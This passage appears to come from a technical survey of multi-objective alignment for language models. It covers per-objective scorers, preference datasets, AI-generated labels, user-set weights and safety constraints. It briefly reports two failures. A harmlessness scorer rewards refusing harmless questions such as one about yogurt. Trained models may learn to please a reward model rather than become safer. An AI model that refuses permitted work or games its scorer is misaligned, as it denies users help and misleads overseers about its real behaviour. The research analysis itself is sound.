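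A more direct check would be to hold out some of the user's choices and try to predict them, but this uses up scarce data. If a user has answered 15 questions and the developer holds out five, random guessing will still get at least four of the five right 19% of the time.

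## Whether each objective can have its own labelled data

Chidambaram and colleagues criticised MODPO and similar methods partly because people would have to rate answers separately for safety, accuracy and every other objective. But most of these methods need only a scorer for each objective, which can be anything that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Examples include a reward model that someone else has published, a simple rule such as a word count, or a language model with grading instructions.

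### What each method needs

The most demanding methods need the same answers to be labelled for every objective. Gupta and colleagues cite Controllable Preference Optimization (CPO), a 2024 method related to DPO, as an example. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues at HydroX AI, 2025) describes a single reward model trained on about 7,000 examples, each rated for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety.

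At the other extreme, *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) starts with only a written description of each objective, such as "use concise language". *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) falls in between, because its editing model needs full labels for the objectives it trains on, but users can describe new ones in words afterwards.

| What the developer must have | Methods |
|---|---|
| Labels for every objective on the same answers | CPO, the HydroX AI reward model, MetaAligner during training |
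| A labelled dataset for each objective, possibly with different prompts | Expert models trained with DPO, for averaging or multi-objective decoding |
| A scorer for each objective | MORLHF, Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context, Panacea, MO-ODPO, MAESTRO, MODPO (which uses a preference dataset in place of one scorer), Preference Orchestrator (which also needs ordinary preference data), BPM (which also needs an expert for each objective) |
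| A written description of each objective | MATO, MetaAligner for objectives added after training |

MODPO, the main target of the criticism, needs one preference dataset and scorers for the remaining objectives. Zhou and colleagues note that these scorers can come from public sources. A developer who has a scorer for every objective can replace the preference dataset with coin-toss labels, as MODPO does when an objective has zero weight.

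Multi-objective methods need a separate score for each objective, but they don't generally need a separate labelled dataset for each. Public reward models can provide these scores, though they are trained on somebody's labels, so in many cases another team has already done the labelling. Some objectives can be scored without anyone labelling data for them. Gupta and colleagues scored the factual consistency of summaries with a model that judges whether one text follows from another, so they didn't need people to compare summaries for accuracy.

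### How people built the datasets

Research teams have collected separate labels for each objective in different ways. Anthropic's comparisons, usually called HH-RLHF, cover helpfulness and harmlessness in separate conversations. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected both judgements on the same answers. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) introduced QA-Feedback, in which workers mark specific faults. *HelpSteer* (2023) uses numerical ratings from people, and *UltraFeedback* (2023) uses ratings from GPT-4.

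| Dataset | Size | Who labelled it | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness, 44,000 for harmlessness | Crowdworkers, mostly in the US | The more helpful reply in some conversations, the more harmful reply in others |
| BeaverTails | 361,903 comparisons for each quality | Over 70 crowdworkers | Helpfulness and harmlessness of the same answers |
| QA-Feedback | One answer marked in detail and six pairs compared per question | Crowdworkers | Three types of error, plus overall preference |
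| HelpSteer | 37,120 answers | Annotators in the US | Five qualities, each rated from 0 to 4 |
| UltraFeedback | 64,000 prompts with four answers each | GPT-4 | Instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness |

The helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF differ in how their conversations developed, as well as in the question put to workers. Bai and colleagues had each conversation continue from the reply the worker chose. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the better reply, so their conversations tended to improve, while workers trying to provoke harm chose the worse one and their conversations deteriorated. Bai and colleagues think this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have workers mostly choose the better reply. The halves also became more unequal in size, because after the first 86,000 comparisons the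 researchers added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness.

Ji and colleagues removed that difference by asking for both judgements on the same answers. They took prompts written to provoke harmful responses, had a 7-billion-parameter model called Alpaca answer each one several times, and put the answers through two stages:

1. Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them.
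2. Annotators ranked the answers to a prompt twice, by helpfulness and by harmlessness. Safe answers always had to rank above unsafe ones for harmlessness.

Annotators had instructions to ignore harm when judging helpfulness, so accurate step-by-step directions for making methamphetamine would rank as very helpful and extremely harmful. Annotators seem to have kept the two judgments separate, because the scores of a reward model trained on the helpfulness rankings did not correlate significantly with the safety labels.

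Annotators agreed on 82% of safety labels, but only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons. If all pairs were equally hard and annotators chose independently, 62% agreement would mean each annotator picked the better answer about 75% of the time.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether separate labels help. They had annotators rank answers by a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a model on that single ranking. According to GPT-4, it beat Alpaca in 65% of comparisons for helpfulness and 69% for harmlessness. A model trained on separate rankings beat Alpaca in 86% and 83%. Some of the gain may come from two other things the second model had: the safety labels from the first stage and a training algorithm that adjusted the penalty for harm during training.

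### Scorers that meet unfamiliar prompts

BeaverTails is unusual among labelled datasets. Gupta and colleagues observe that datasets for different objectives usually have different prompts, and that labelling every answer on every objective would be laborious and probably expensive, even with an AI doing it. The common solution is to train a separate scorer on each dataset and apply it to every answer. A harmlessness scorer trained only on prompts meant to provoke harm, for example, then has to judge answers to recipe requests.

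This may explain the yogurt refusals that Lee and colleagues found. When the data consists of provocations, refusing is nearly always the less harmful choice, and the scorer sees no ordinary questions from which to learn when a refusal is pointless. Suppose refusals won 90% of the harmlessness comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2, and the scorer learned to reward refusal itself. It would then give a refusal the same 2.2 advantage on a question about yogurt. A proper answer might lead by 5 on helpfulness, which corresponds to a 99% majority, but the refusal would still have the higher weighted sum whenever the weight on harmlessness is above about 0.7.

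BeaverTails doesn't solve this problem, because all its prompts are also meant to provoke harmful answers. It does label the same answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer can see how the two trade off on those prompts. But a scorer for either one still wouldn't have been trained on ordinary prompts, such as a question about yogurt.

Developers can fill the gaps in a dataset by running every scorer on every answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues used public scorers for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour on HH-RLHF, which nobody had labelled for humour. Every answer then has a score for every objective, but any mistake the humour scorer makes, for example on a conversation about bereavement, becomes a training label.

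### Ratings that move together

Asking one person to rate the same answer on several qualities avoids mismatched prompts. It doesn't guarantee that the ratings contain separate information. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the successor to HelpSteer, reports how strongly each of the other ratings correlates with helpfulness in the two datasets:

| Rating | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
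| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.94, so correctness accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness. Their relative weights therefore matter much less than a user might expect. With both ratings on the same scale, a weighted sum that gives 0.8 to helpfulness and 0.2 to correctness has a correlation of 0.98 with one that reverses the weights, so the two sums rank the answers almost identically. When complexity replaces correctness, the correlation between the two sums is 0.60.

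There are at least two possible explanations for the correlation between helpfulness and correctness ratings. Annotators might form an overall impression of an answer and let it influence every rating, in which case the correctness labels partly measure helpfulness. Or the ratings could be accurate, since a wrong answer usually isn't much help. Either way, the data contain few answers that are helpful but wrong, or correct but useless, and a scorer needs those to learn the difference between the two qualities.

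Sometimes the definitions of two objectives overlap. UltraFeedback's written principle for helpfulness includes accuracy as well as relevance and engagement, while a separate principle covers truthfulness. Giving each a weight of 0.5 would therefore count accuracy twice.

### Why honesty is hard to label

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Annotators often can't check either.

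Bai and colleagues found an example of the first difficulty. Their reward model chose correctly in 86% of a set of test comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but was confidently wrong in three. In all three, one answer admitted ignorance and the other was thorough, well written and misleading. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and one answer apologised for not knowing. The reward model strongly preferred the other answer, which claimed that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of their votes. There are actually 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes.

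Anthropic's researchers had written that answer themselves, so it was probably unlike anything in the training data. The crowdworkers' labels were still somewhat useful for this purpose, since after training the larger models improved on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives truthful answers. But if workers don't check facts, they will give a fluent false answer the same label as a fluent true one.

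QA-Feedback gives workers reference passages so that they can check answers. Workers mark three types of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; facts that the passages contradict or don't support; and missing information. They agreed more on each of these than on which of two answers was better overall, because the definitions were more concrete. Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, no longer than comparing four answers to the same question.

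The label then means "consistent with the passages", which is narrower than "true". A model trained on such labels would learn to repeat errors in the passages. Many questions people ask also have no reference passage.

None of this shows what the model believes. Suppose a model is unsure whether somebody was born in 1841 or 1843, but states 1841 without expressing doubt. If 1841 is right, an annotator with an encyclopaedia will mark the answer correct and can't tell from the text that the model was guessing. GPT-4 has the same problem when it rates other models' answers for honesty in UltraFeedback. It can detect whether an answer expresses doubt, but it has to guess whether the doubt was warranted.

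### Labels written by AI

If human labels are expensive or unreliable, a language model can provide the labels instead. *Constitutional AI* (2022) trained a model to be helpful and harmless using human labels for helpfulness only, while an AI judged harm using written principles. UltraFeedback has no human ratings for any of its four qualities.

Evidence that AI judges agree with people is mixed. Ji and colleagues gave 140 provocative prompts to four models and had people, GPT-4 and a smaller moderation model judge whether each answer was safe. GPT-4 matched the human judgements better than the moderation model did. All three agreed closely about models with good safety training and less about models without it. AI labellers are therefore least dependable on harmful answers, which a harmlessness scorer most needs to learn from.

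Written grading instructions, or rubrics, make AI ratings more consistent, but they can hide a trade-off inside a single score. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rates instruction-following from 1 to 5. An answer can get a 3 if it meets the task's goal but neglects its restrictions, if it does the reverse, or if it addresses both with slight deviations. If a user asks for a persuasive letter in under 100 words, a very persuasive letter of 300 words, an unpersuasive one of 90 and a fairly persuasive one of 110 could all score 3. A user who cares mostly about length can't express that preference by changing the weight on instruction-following. Someone would have to split instruction-following into two objectives and write a rubric for each.

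AI judges also make it easy to evaluate a model with the same scorer used to train it. Li and colleagues used their four-part reward model both to train language models and to measure their improvement. The safety score of their smallest model rose from 0.42 to 0.70, but some of that rise could come from the model learning to produce what the reward model scores highly rather than becoming safer.

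An AI labeller replaces most of the human labelling, but people still have to choose the objectives, such as honesty or harmlessness, and write down what each one means.

### Objectives that users describe in words

MetaAligner, a separate model that edits another model's answers, makes it easier to add an objective after training. Suppose one answer in a pair is better on helpfulness and honesty and the other is better on truthfulness. MetaAligner is trained to rewrite the second answer as the first when instructed to improve helpfulness and honesty, and to rewrite the first as the second when instructed to improve truthfulness. Where the answers tie on an objective, the instruction is to produce an equally good version. Because the objectives appear as text in the instruction, a user can later type in one for which there were no labels.

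Yang, Liu and colleagues trained three editing models, with 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback's four qualities. The editors then revised a 70-billion-parameter model's answers to 2,700 prompts, with six new objectives added one at a time: specific, factual, readable, fair, repeat and length. GPT-4 compared the revised answers with reference answers from the dataset. With the 7-billion-parameter editor, the win rate rose by 25 percentage points for specificity, 17.5 for readability and 14.5 for factuality. Across all six objectives, win rates averaged 48.5% with that editor and 61% with the largest. The smallest editor barely improved the win rate for most objectives.

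This is good evidence that a description can substitute for some labels, but "factual" is very close to "truthful", for which the editor had labels. GPT-4 also both wrote the UltraFeedback labels and judged the results, so the editor may have learned to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly. The objectives with labels generally still did better than those without. Adding fairness made the answers less readable and less factual, and the user cannot reduce this effect because MetaAligner takes a list of objectives without weights.

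MATO does take weights, and needs no training. It builds on the same idea as multi-objective decoding, but replaces the trained experts with copies of one model that have different instructions. The score of a token for objective k is

β × log [ π₀(token | prompt, description k) / π₀(token | prompt) ]

If telling the model to be concise raises a token's probability from 10% to 20%, that token scores β × ln 2, or about 0.69β, for conciseness. A description the model can't interpret changes no probabilities, so every token scores zero. The method combines copies of the model that each have one description, as multi-objective decoding does, and also multiplies in the probabilities from a copy that has all the descriptions. It then amplifies the result over 80 small updates before choosing each token.

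The weights don't stay where the user put them. As the answer grows, MATO adds up each objective's scores and shifts weight toward the one that is behind:

new weight of k ∝ initial weight of k × exp(−total score of k / τ)

With τ = 1 (the value used in the experiments) and equal initial weights, an objective's weight for the next token drops to 27% if the objective is ahead by 1, and to 5% if it is ahead by 3. This stops one objective from crowding out the rest, but an auditor would need a record of the whole process, not just the stated weights, to know which weights produced the answer.

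In the main test, Luo and colleagues gave each of 945 questions four preferences drawn from a list of 107. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5 on each preference, using ready-made rubrics. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 43% of ordinary answers scored at least 3 on all four preferences. Writing the preferences into the prompt raised this to 70%, and MATO reached 75%, so most of the benefit came from telling the model what the user wanted. MATO's advantage over plain prompting was clearer when the researchers varied the balance between helpfulness and humour, because its answers followed the changes in the weights better. However, MATO takes 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for a model trained with MORLHF, so a 500-token answer takes 80 seconds instead of 25.

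*ORBIT* (2026) also works without ratings. It uses pairs of contrasting prompts to find the internal activity in the model that corresponds to helpful, coherent and concise answers, and then adjusts that activity.

Methods like these address part of the criticism from Chidambaram and colleagues, because the developer no longer has to fix the list of objectives before collecting data. In the manager's plan example, an employee could add an objective at once by typing "recommend raising disagreements openly". Checking that it works is harder, because nobody has a scorer or a rubric for an objective that an employee has just made up. Luo and colleagues still relied on two trained scorers to measure the trade-off between helpfulness and humour. Their method also does not infer preferences, so an employee who dislikes the advice without knowing why would not know what to type.

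## Whether people can state the weights they want

Once every objective has a scorer, someone still has to choose the weights. In benchmark tests of MODPO, Rewarded Soups, MAESTRO and similar methods, researchers instead try a range of weights and score the resulting answers with reward models. These tests can show that the model becomes more helpful when the weight on helpfulness goes up, but not whether a person who wants a particular kind of answer could find the weight that produces it.

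### What people say matters and what they choose

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) compared people's stated priorities with their choices. Its system, OPEN, recommends news articles. GPT-4 first lists ten features an article might have, such as whether it discusses science. OPEN then asks the user to choose between pairs of invented articles, each with two of the features. From these choices, it infers a weight for every feature with the Bradley-Terry model. It picks each question to reveal as much as possible about the weights.

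The participants were native English speakers in the United States, with about 40 in each version of the study. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two real New York Times articles 15 times, seeing only the headline and opening lines of each.

Handa and colleagues also had users rank the ten features by importance. They turned each ranking into weights that fell either by equal steps or exponentially from one rank to the next, and used them to predict the 15 choices. These weights predicted the choices poorly, and less well than the weights OPEN had inferred.

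The researchers add that people find weights much harder to specify than rankings. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, because nobody was asked to state a numerical weight. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the participants. If ten weights fall by equal steps from 10 to 1, the top feature gets 18% of the total, even for someone who cares about little else. A ranking by importance also doesn't record direction. A person who can't stand celebrity news might rank it first because it decides what they skip, and a positive weight would then favor the articles they want to avoid. With numerical weights, including negative ones, participants could have expressed both how much a feature mattered and whether they wanted more or less of it.

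Other versions of the study suggest that the form of the question matters a lot. In one, participants saw a bare list of features for each option instead of a written question with example articles. Their answers became significantly less useful for predicting their choices, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". A slider marked "helpfulness: 0.7" is at least as abstract as these lists. In another version, GPT-4 asked open-ended questions and people replied in their own words. When GPT-4 also made the predictions, these replies were far more useful than choices between pairs, although OPEN's combination of choices and inferred weights did best overall. People could evidently give useful descriptions of what they wanted, so the difficulty may be in turning those descriptions into numbers.

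People may also know less about their tastes in AI answers than about their tastes in news, which is a familiar subject. The PRISM conversations would allow a more direct test. Vamplew and colleagues point out that PRISM records how important each participant considers qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity, and how they rated answers on each one. A researcher could use the stated importance as weights and check how often the weighted sum picks the answer the participant preferred.

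### A number without a unit

To choose a weight, even someone who knows exactly what they want has to know what effect it will have. The effect depends on the scale of the scores, as the wasp-nest example showed. In the Bradley-Terry model, that scale depends on how consistently the labellers agreed.

Suppose answer A is more concise than answer B, and 90% of labels for conciseness favour A. B is more honest, but few labellers check facts, so only 60% of labels for honesty favour B. The reward gaps are ln 9, or 2.2, for conciseness and ln 1.5, or 0.41, for honesty. With equal weights, A gains 1.1 from conciseness and loses 0.2 on honesty, so A wins. Conciseness counted more than five times as much as honesty, although the user asked for them to count equally. The user would have to put 84% of the weight on honesty for the two to cancel out.

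Now suppose the developer hires fact-checkers, and agreement on honesty rises to 90%. This raises the honesty gap to 2.2, the same as the conciseness gap. If a user had settled on a weight of 84% for honesty, honesty would now count more than five times as much as conciseness, although neither the answers nor the user's values have changed. A large reward gap means that people agree about which answer has more of a quality, so the gap can grow even when the quality matters no more than before.

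The usual remedy is to normalise each objective's scores by dividing them by their standard deviation over a sample of answers. If the original gaps of 2.2 and 0.41 were each one standard deviation, both would become 1 and would count equally under equal weights. Normalising also removes the effect of changing units, such as grading out of twenty instead of ten.

Normalised scores still depend on the prompts used to calculate the standard deviation. Suppose harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 2 for answers to provocative prompts and 0.2 for answers to cooking questions. A difference of 0.4 becomes 0.2 if the developer normalises on the provocative prompts and 2 if they use the cooking questions. Normalising on the cooking questions would give trivial differences in harmlessness a lot of influence.

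Rewards learned from comparisons have an arbitrary offset for each prompt, so a standard deviation pooled across prompts partly measures those offsets. A developer can avoid this by measuring the spread among answers to the same prompt.

Normalisation cannot settle whether a gain of one standard deviation in honesty is worth the same gain in conciseness. The user has to decide that, and could do so more easily with examples of what each gain looks like. Decision analysts use a similar idea in swing weighting. They ask people to compare an improvement from worst to best on one objective with a worst-to-best improvement on another, rather than asking which objective is more important in general.

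### Equal steps in weight, unequal steps in behaviour

A user might not need to understand the scale if they could move a slider and watch what happens. But behaviour often changes very unevenly along the slider. In the earlier example of two answers with rewards of (2, 0) and (0, 1), the policy behaved almost like a switch at β = 0.1:

| Weight on the first objective | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
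|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first answer | under 0.1% | 2% | 27% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Nearly everything happens between 0.2 and 0.4, and the upper half of the slider does almost nothing.

*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) describes the trade-off as a point that moves along the Pareto front at a varying speed as the weight rises from 0 to 1. Adding up the speed from 0 to w gives the distance covered, and dividing that by the front's total length gives the fraction covered, F(w). To get evenly spaced trade-offs, a developer picks the weights at which F equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. In the two-answer example, if position depends only on the average rewards, F nearly equals the probability of the first answer, so the quarter, half and three-quarter points are at weights of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37.

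For a language model, nobody knows F in advance, so SURF estimates it during training:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train a model for a while on each.
2. Score the models, and add up the distances between neighbouring pairs of scores to estimate F.
3. Blend this estimate with the previous one, and choose new weights that it implies are evenly spaced.
4. Continue training at the new weights, and repeat.

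Jiang and colleagues tried this on Reddit summaries with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, trading summary quality against faithfulness to the post. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring models was 5.9 times the smallest. SURF reduced the average ratio to 2.9, but this is weak evidence on its own because the standard deviation across ten batches of prompts was 5.4. The standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, a less erratic measure, fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

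The method could also give users a better control. Jiang and colleagues note that users can express a preference as a position along the front instead of a weight, and that "halfway along" is more predictable than a weight of 0.5. The scale problem remains, because they measure distance along the front in reward points, so two steps of equal length might look very different to a reader.

### Weights that change with the prompt

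Users would still need to adjust a perfectly even slider if the right trade-off depended on the question. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone asking for advice about a sensitive political topic, who may not know how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. They have no user data on how common this difficulty is. Their Preference Orchestrator predicts a weight vector from each prompt, so the user doesn't have to choose one.

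To train the predictor, the developer takes the preferred answer to each prompt in a preference dataset, scores it on every objective, and converts the scores into target weights:

weight of objective k ∝ exp(score on k / τ)

The temperature τ sets how far the highest score dominates. A small network then learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone.

Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with the predicted weights and compared it with MORLHF at equal weights. Their model won 63.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, while the equal-weight model won 44.2%. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rates were 50.4% and 44.8%. Equal weights seem to have been a weak baseline, since ordinary PPO with one reward model reached 55.3% on Arena-Hard. A better fixed weight vector might have achieved part of the gain. GPT-4o judged the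 answers for general quality, so the results don't show whether the weights suited any particular user.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that adapting the weights is better. It shows that fixed weights fall short by at least an amount that grows with their distance from the best weights for each prompt. But the corresponding result for predicted weights also gives only a minimum shortfall, so it doesn't show that the actual shortfall is small.

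The target weights are questionable because an answer's score on an objective doesn't measure how much anyone cared about that objective. Suppose the preferred answer to a recipe question scores 2 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness. With τ = 1, the target weights are 73% and 27%. Adding 3 to every harmlessness score changes no predicted choice between answers, but it changes the targets to 12% and 88%. Almost any answer to a recipe question is harmless, so a high harmlessness score reveals little about what the person wanted. Methods that infer weights from choices avoid this particular mistake by using the differences between two answers' scores.

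### Choosing from a small menu

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing people how models behave instead of asking them for weights. A user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness might ask for weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and still be surprised by the result. Choosing among a few finished models would let the user compare actual answers. Vamplew and colleagues recommend a similar approach when people can't easily describe what they want as a formula.

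The developer has to choose a menu that leaves nobody badly served. Write J_w(π) for a policy's average weighted-sum reward at weights w, minus any penalty for leaving the reference model. Kim and colleagues require that, for every weight vector w, the menu contains at least one policy π with

J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) × J_w(best policy for w) − δ

where ε is a permitted relative loss and δ a permitted absolute one.

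The wasp-nest example shows why a short menu can be enough. Suppose the menu contains only B, the careful method, and D, the full method without warnings. One of these is the best answer whenever the weight on helpfulness is at least 0.25. Below that, A is best, and the gap between A and B is largest at a weight of 0, where A scores 10 and B scores 8. So at least one of the two answers on the menu scores within 20% of the best for every possible user.

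The algorithm, PALM, builds the menu in three stages:

1. It lays a grid over the possible weights, with finer steps where a weight is small. Moving from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles an objective's influence, while moving from 0.5 to 0.55 barely changes it.
2. It finds the best policy for one grid point at a time, and skips points that an existing policy already serves well enough.
3. It removes policies that the others make redundant.

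The second stage needs a way to judge a policy without knowing the best possible score. Kim and colleagues set an upper limit on that score, using the fact that the best score at a weight between two others can't exceed the straight line between the best scores at those two. In the wasp-nest example, the best scores are 8.0 at a weight of 0.2 and 8.4 at 0.8, so the best score at 0.5 can be at most 8.2. The actual best score there is 7.0, so the limit holds but is 1.2 too high.

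| Task | Objectives | Grid points | Policies optimised | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| General assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer prompts | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

These menus are much smaller than the theory requires. Kim and colleagues prove that PALM needs at most

d × (2 + (6/μ) × ln(1/α))^(d−1)

policies for d objectives, where smaller values of μ and α mean tighter tolerances. With μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, which allow a relative loss of up to 10% plus an absolute loss, the limit is about 1,100 policies for two objectives and over 900,000 for three. That a handful is enough is an experimental finding, and it might not hold for other objectives.

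PALM's menus generally had a smaller worst-case loss than menus of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights. One example helps explain why. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model with equal weights on the two objectives gave almost the same answer as one of the extreme models, so an evenly spaced menu of three offered only two clearly different answers. PALM's middle model, with weights of 0.70 and 0.30, answered differently from both extreme models.

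Reward models measured all these losses, and no users chose from the menus. The guarantee also covers only people whose preferences fit the weighted sum. Someone who wanted C in the wasp-nest example still wouldn't find it, and someone who cares about an unscored quality such as directness might find nothing suitable. Even a user whose preferences fit has to judge each model from sample answers, which might not cover the kind of question they care about.

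### Correcting inferred preferences in words

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a system that infers from a person's choices what they want, describes its inferences in ordinary language, and lets the person correct them.

A language model finds suitable descriptions by writing reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condensing those reasons into a short list of named dimensions. For films these include emotional depth and humour, and for moral dilemmas they include privacy and respect for tradition. The language model then compares options on each dimension, and the system uses these judgements to learn which direction in a numerical representation of the text corresponds to each dimension. The system can then learn a person's weights on the dimensions by ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting.

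Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Everyone made 20 choices. About a third of the participants gave no other feedback. The rest saw three statements after each choice about what it seemed to reveal. Some of them could keep or delete each statement, while others could move it along a five-step scale, which for films ran from wanting to skip something to loving it. The final weights θ minimise

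−log(probability of the choices) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ contains the average feedback on each dimension. The term with λ keeps the weights from growing too large, and μ sets how strongly the feedback pulls on them.

Using the five-step scale is close to asking people for weights, except that they answer in words while looking at a choice they have just made. The table compares models fitted with and without this feedback. The accuracy column gives the change, in percentage points, in how accurately the models predict choices left out of the fitting. The preference column gives the average rating on a six-point scale, where a positive number favours the summary that used the feedback.

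| Experiment and type of feedback | Accuracy | Preference for the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or delete | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five-step scale | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or delete | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films, five-step scale | +2.6 | +1.37 |

In three of the four cases, people's corrections added information that their choices hadn't. The benefit was largest after a few choices and shrank as people made more. This is the best evidence here that ordinary people can usefully state how much they care about something, as long as they have a starting value to correct.

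The exception is the third row, where people clearly preferred the summaries that used their feedback, although the feedback didn't improve the predictions at all. Perhaps they liked seeing their own corrections in the summaries. The comparison isn't exact, because participants judged summaries from the original settings, and Wojtowicz and colleagues tuned the models again before measuring accuracy. Still, a company that asked users whether its description of them sounded right could get enthusiastic approval for a description that predicts nothing new.

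The system may also work less well for AI answers, which Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed but did not test with people. Fifteen dimensions, such as conciseness, structure and depth, captured only 6% of the variation between answers, while ten or fifteen dimensions captured about 15 to 17% in the other domains. Much of the remaining variation may be irrelevant to what people want, but some of it could explain why they prefer one answer to another.

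### Which weights should be the user's

All of these methods try to find the user's weights and then follow them. That can be a mistake, as a sample prompt from Lee and colleagues, who developed MAESTRO, shows: "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful. How can I make a bomb?" Anyone who can type those percentages can also swap them. Suppose working instructions score 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores the reverse. At the original weights, the refusal totals 8 and the instructions total 2. Swapping the weights reverses those totals, so the instructions score higher. The people the bomb might injure have no say in the weights either way.

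Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a weighted sum is appropriate only if developers can measure the objectives, compare them on a common scale, rely on them to stay the same across contexts, and legitimately trade one for another. Length and tone can often meet these conditions. But being useful or reassuring doesn't make an answer acceptable if it breaches privacy or is false. Where safety, privacy or truthfulness is at stake, they would first rule out answers that violate a constraint, and apply the user's preferences only to the remaining answers. This is a position paper, so it supports the proposal with arguments rather than experiments.

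In the wasp-nest example, the developer could require a harmlessness score of at least 4, which rules out D whatever the user's weights. A user with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness would then get C, the full method with one brief warning. The constraint removes a dangerous answer and also makes available a compromise that no weights could select before.

The constraint has to apply to each answer rather than to the average, because a model that refuses nine out of ten requests for help building a bomb and answers the tenth still has an average harmlessness score of 9 out of 10.

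A constraint works only as well as the model that scores it. The harmlessness model that favoured refusing to discuss yogurt would do more damage as a constraint than as one term in a sum, because users couldn't reduce its weight. The right constraint also depends on the situation. A ban on false claims suits a patient asking about a drug but would hinder a novelist writing a con man's speech. Zhou, Chen and He want the system to work out which constraints apply, and to ask a question or admit uncertainty when it can't tell. This requires the system to recognise the context, which may be no easier than choosing weights.

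Someone also has to set the threshold for a safety constraint. *Rewarded soups* objected to developers fixing trade-offs that users can neither see nor undo, and a safety constraint gives developers back some of that power. One reasonable approach is to divide the decisions by who bears the consequences. A user who asks for more humour or less detail mostly affects their own experience, so they can set that weight. Vamplew and colleagues count everyone affected by a system's decisions as a stakeholder, and on that view neither the user nor the developer should set the threshold alone when other people are at risk. Risks that fall mainly on the user are harder to place. An adult who wants the full method for the wasp nest may have good reason to accept the danger, but if there are children in the garden, they are at risk too.

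A company that offers a menu of models still has to make this decision. PALM is meant to provide a good option for every weight vector, including those that give safety no weight, and one of the three models on the safety menu in the rabbit example was trained with no weight on safety. To ensure a minimum level of safety, the company would have to exclude such weights before building the menu. It could then review and attack each of the few remaining models before release, which it couldn't do for every position of a slider.

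## What can be learned when nobody knows whose preference is whose

Many preference datasets record which answer won but not who chose it. Developers usually pool the comparisons and train one model on them. Where people disagree, the model must still rank the answers, so training combines their preferences by a rule that nobody deliberately chose.

### The voting rule inside pooled training

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this rule is Borda count, an old voting system. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the result to DPO, whose implied rewards rank answers in the same order.

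The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. With unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score, every answer a satisfies

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a beats b)

where b is a randomly drawn alternative. The right-hand side is a's Borda count. The left-hand side rises with r(a) and is the same function of r(a) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count always gets a higher reward.

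If everyone shared one reward function, this order would match it. With several types of user, the order can differ from that of the average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
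| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Wins against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Types A and C prefer it to the short summary 73% of the time, and type B does 5% of the time, for an average of 50.3%. The comparison with the long summary is symmetric, with the same average.

A lead of 0.5 percentage points can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose the reference model gives the three lengths equal probability and β is 0.1. A policy trained on the average reward would write a medium summary less than 2% of the time, while one trained with DPO would do so 36% of the time.

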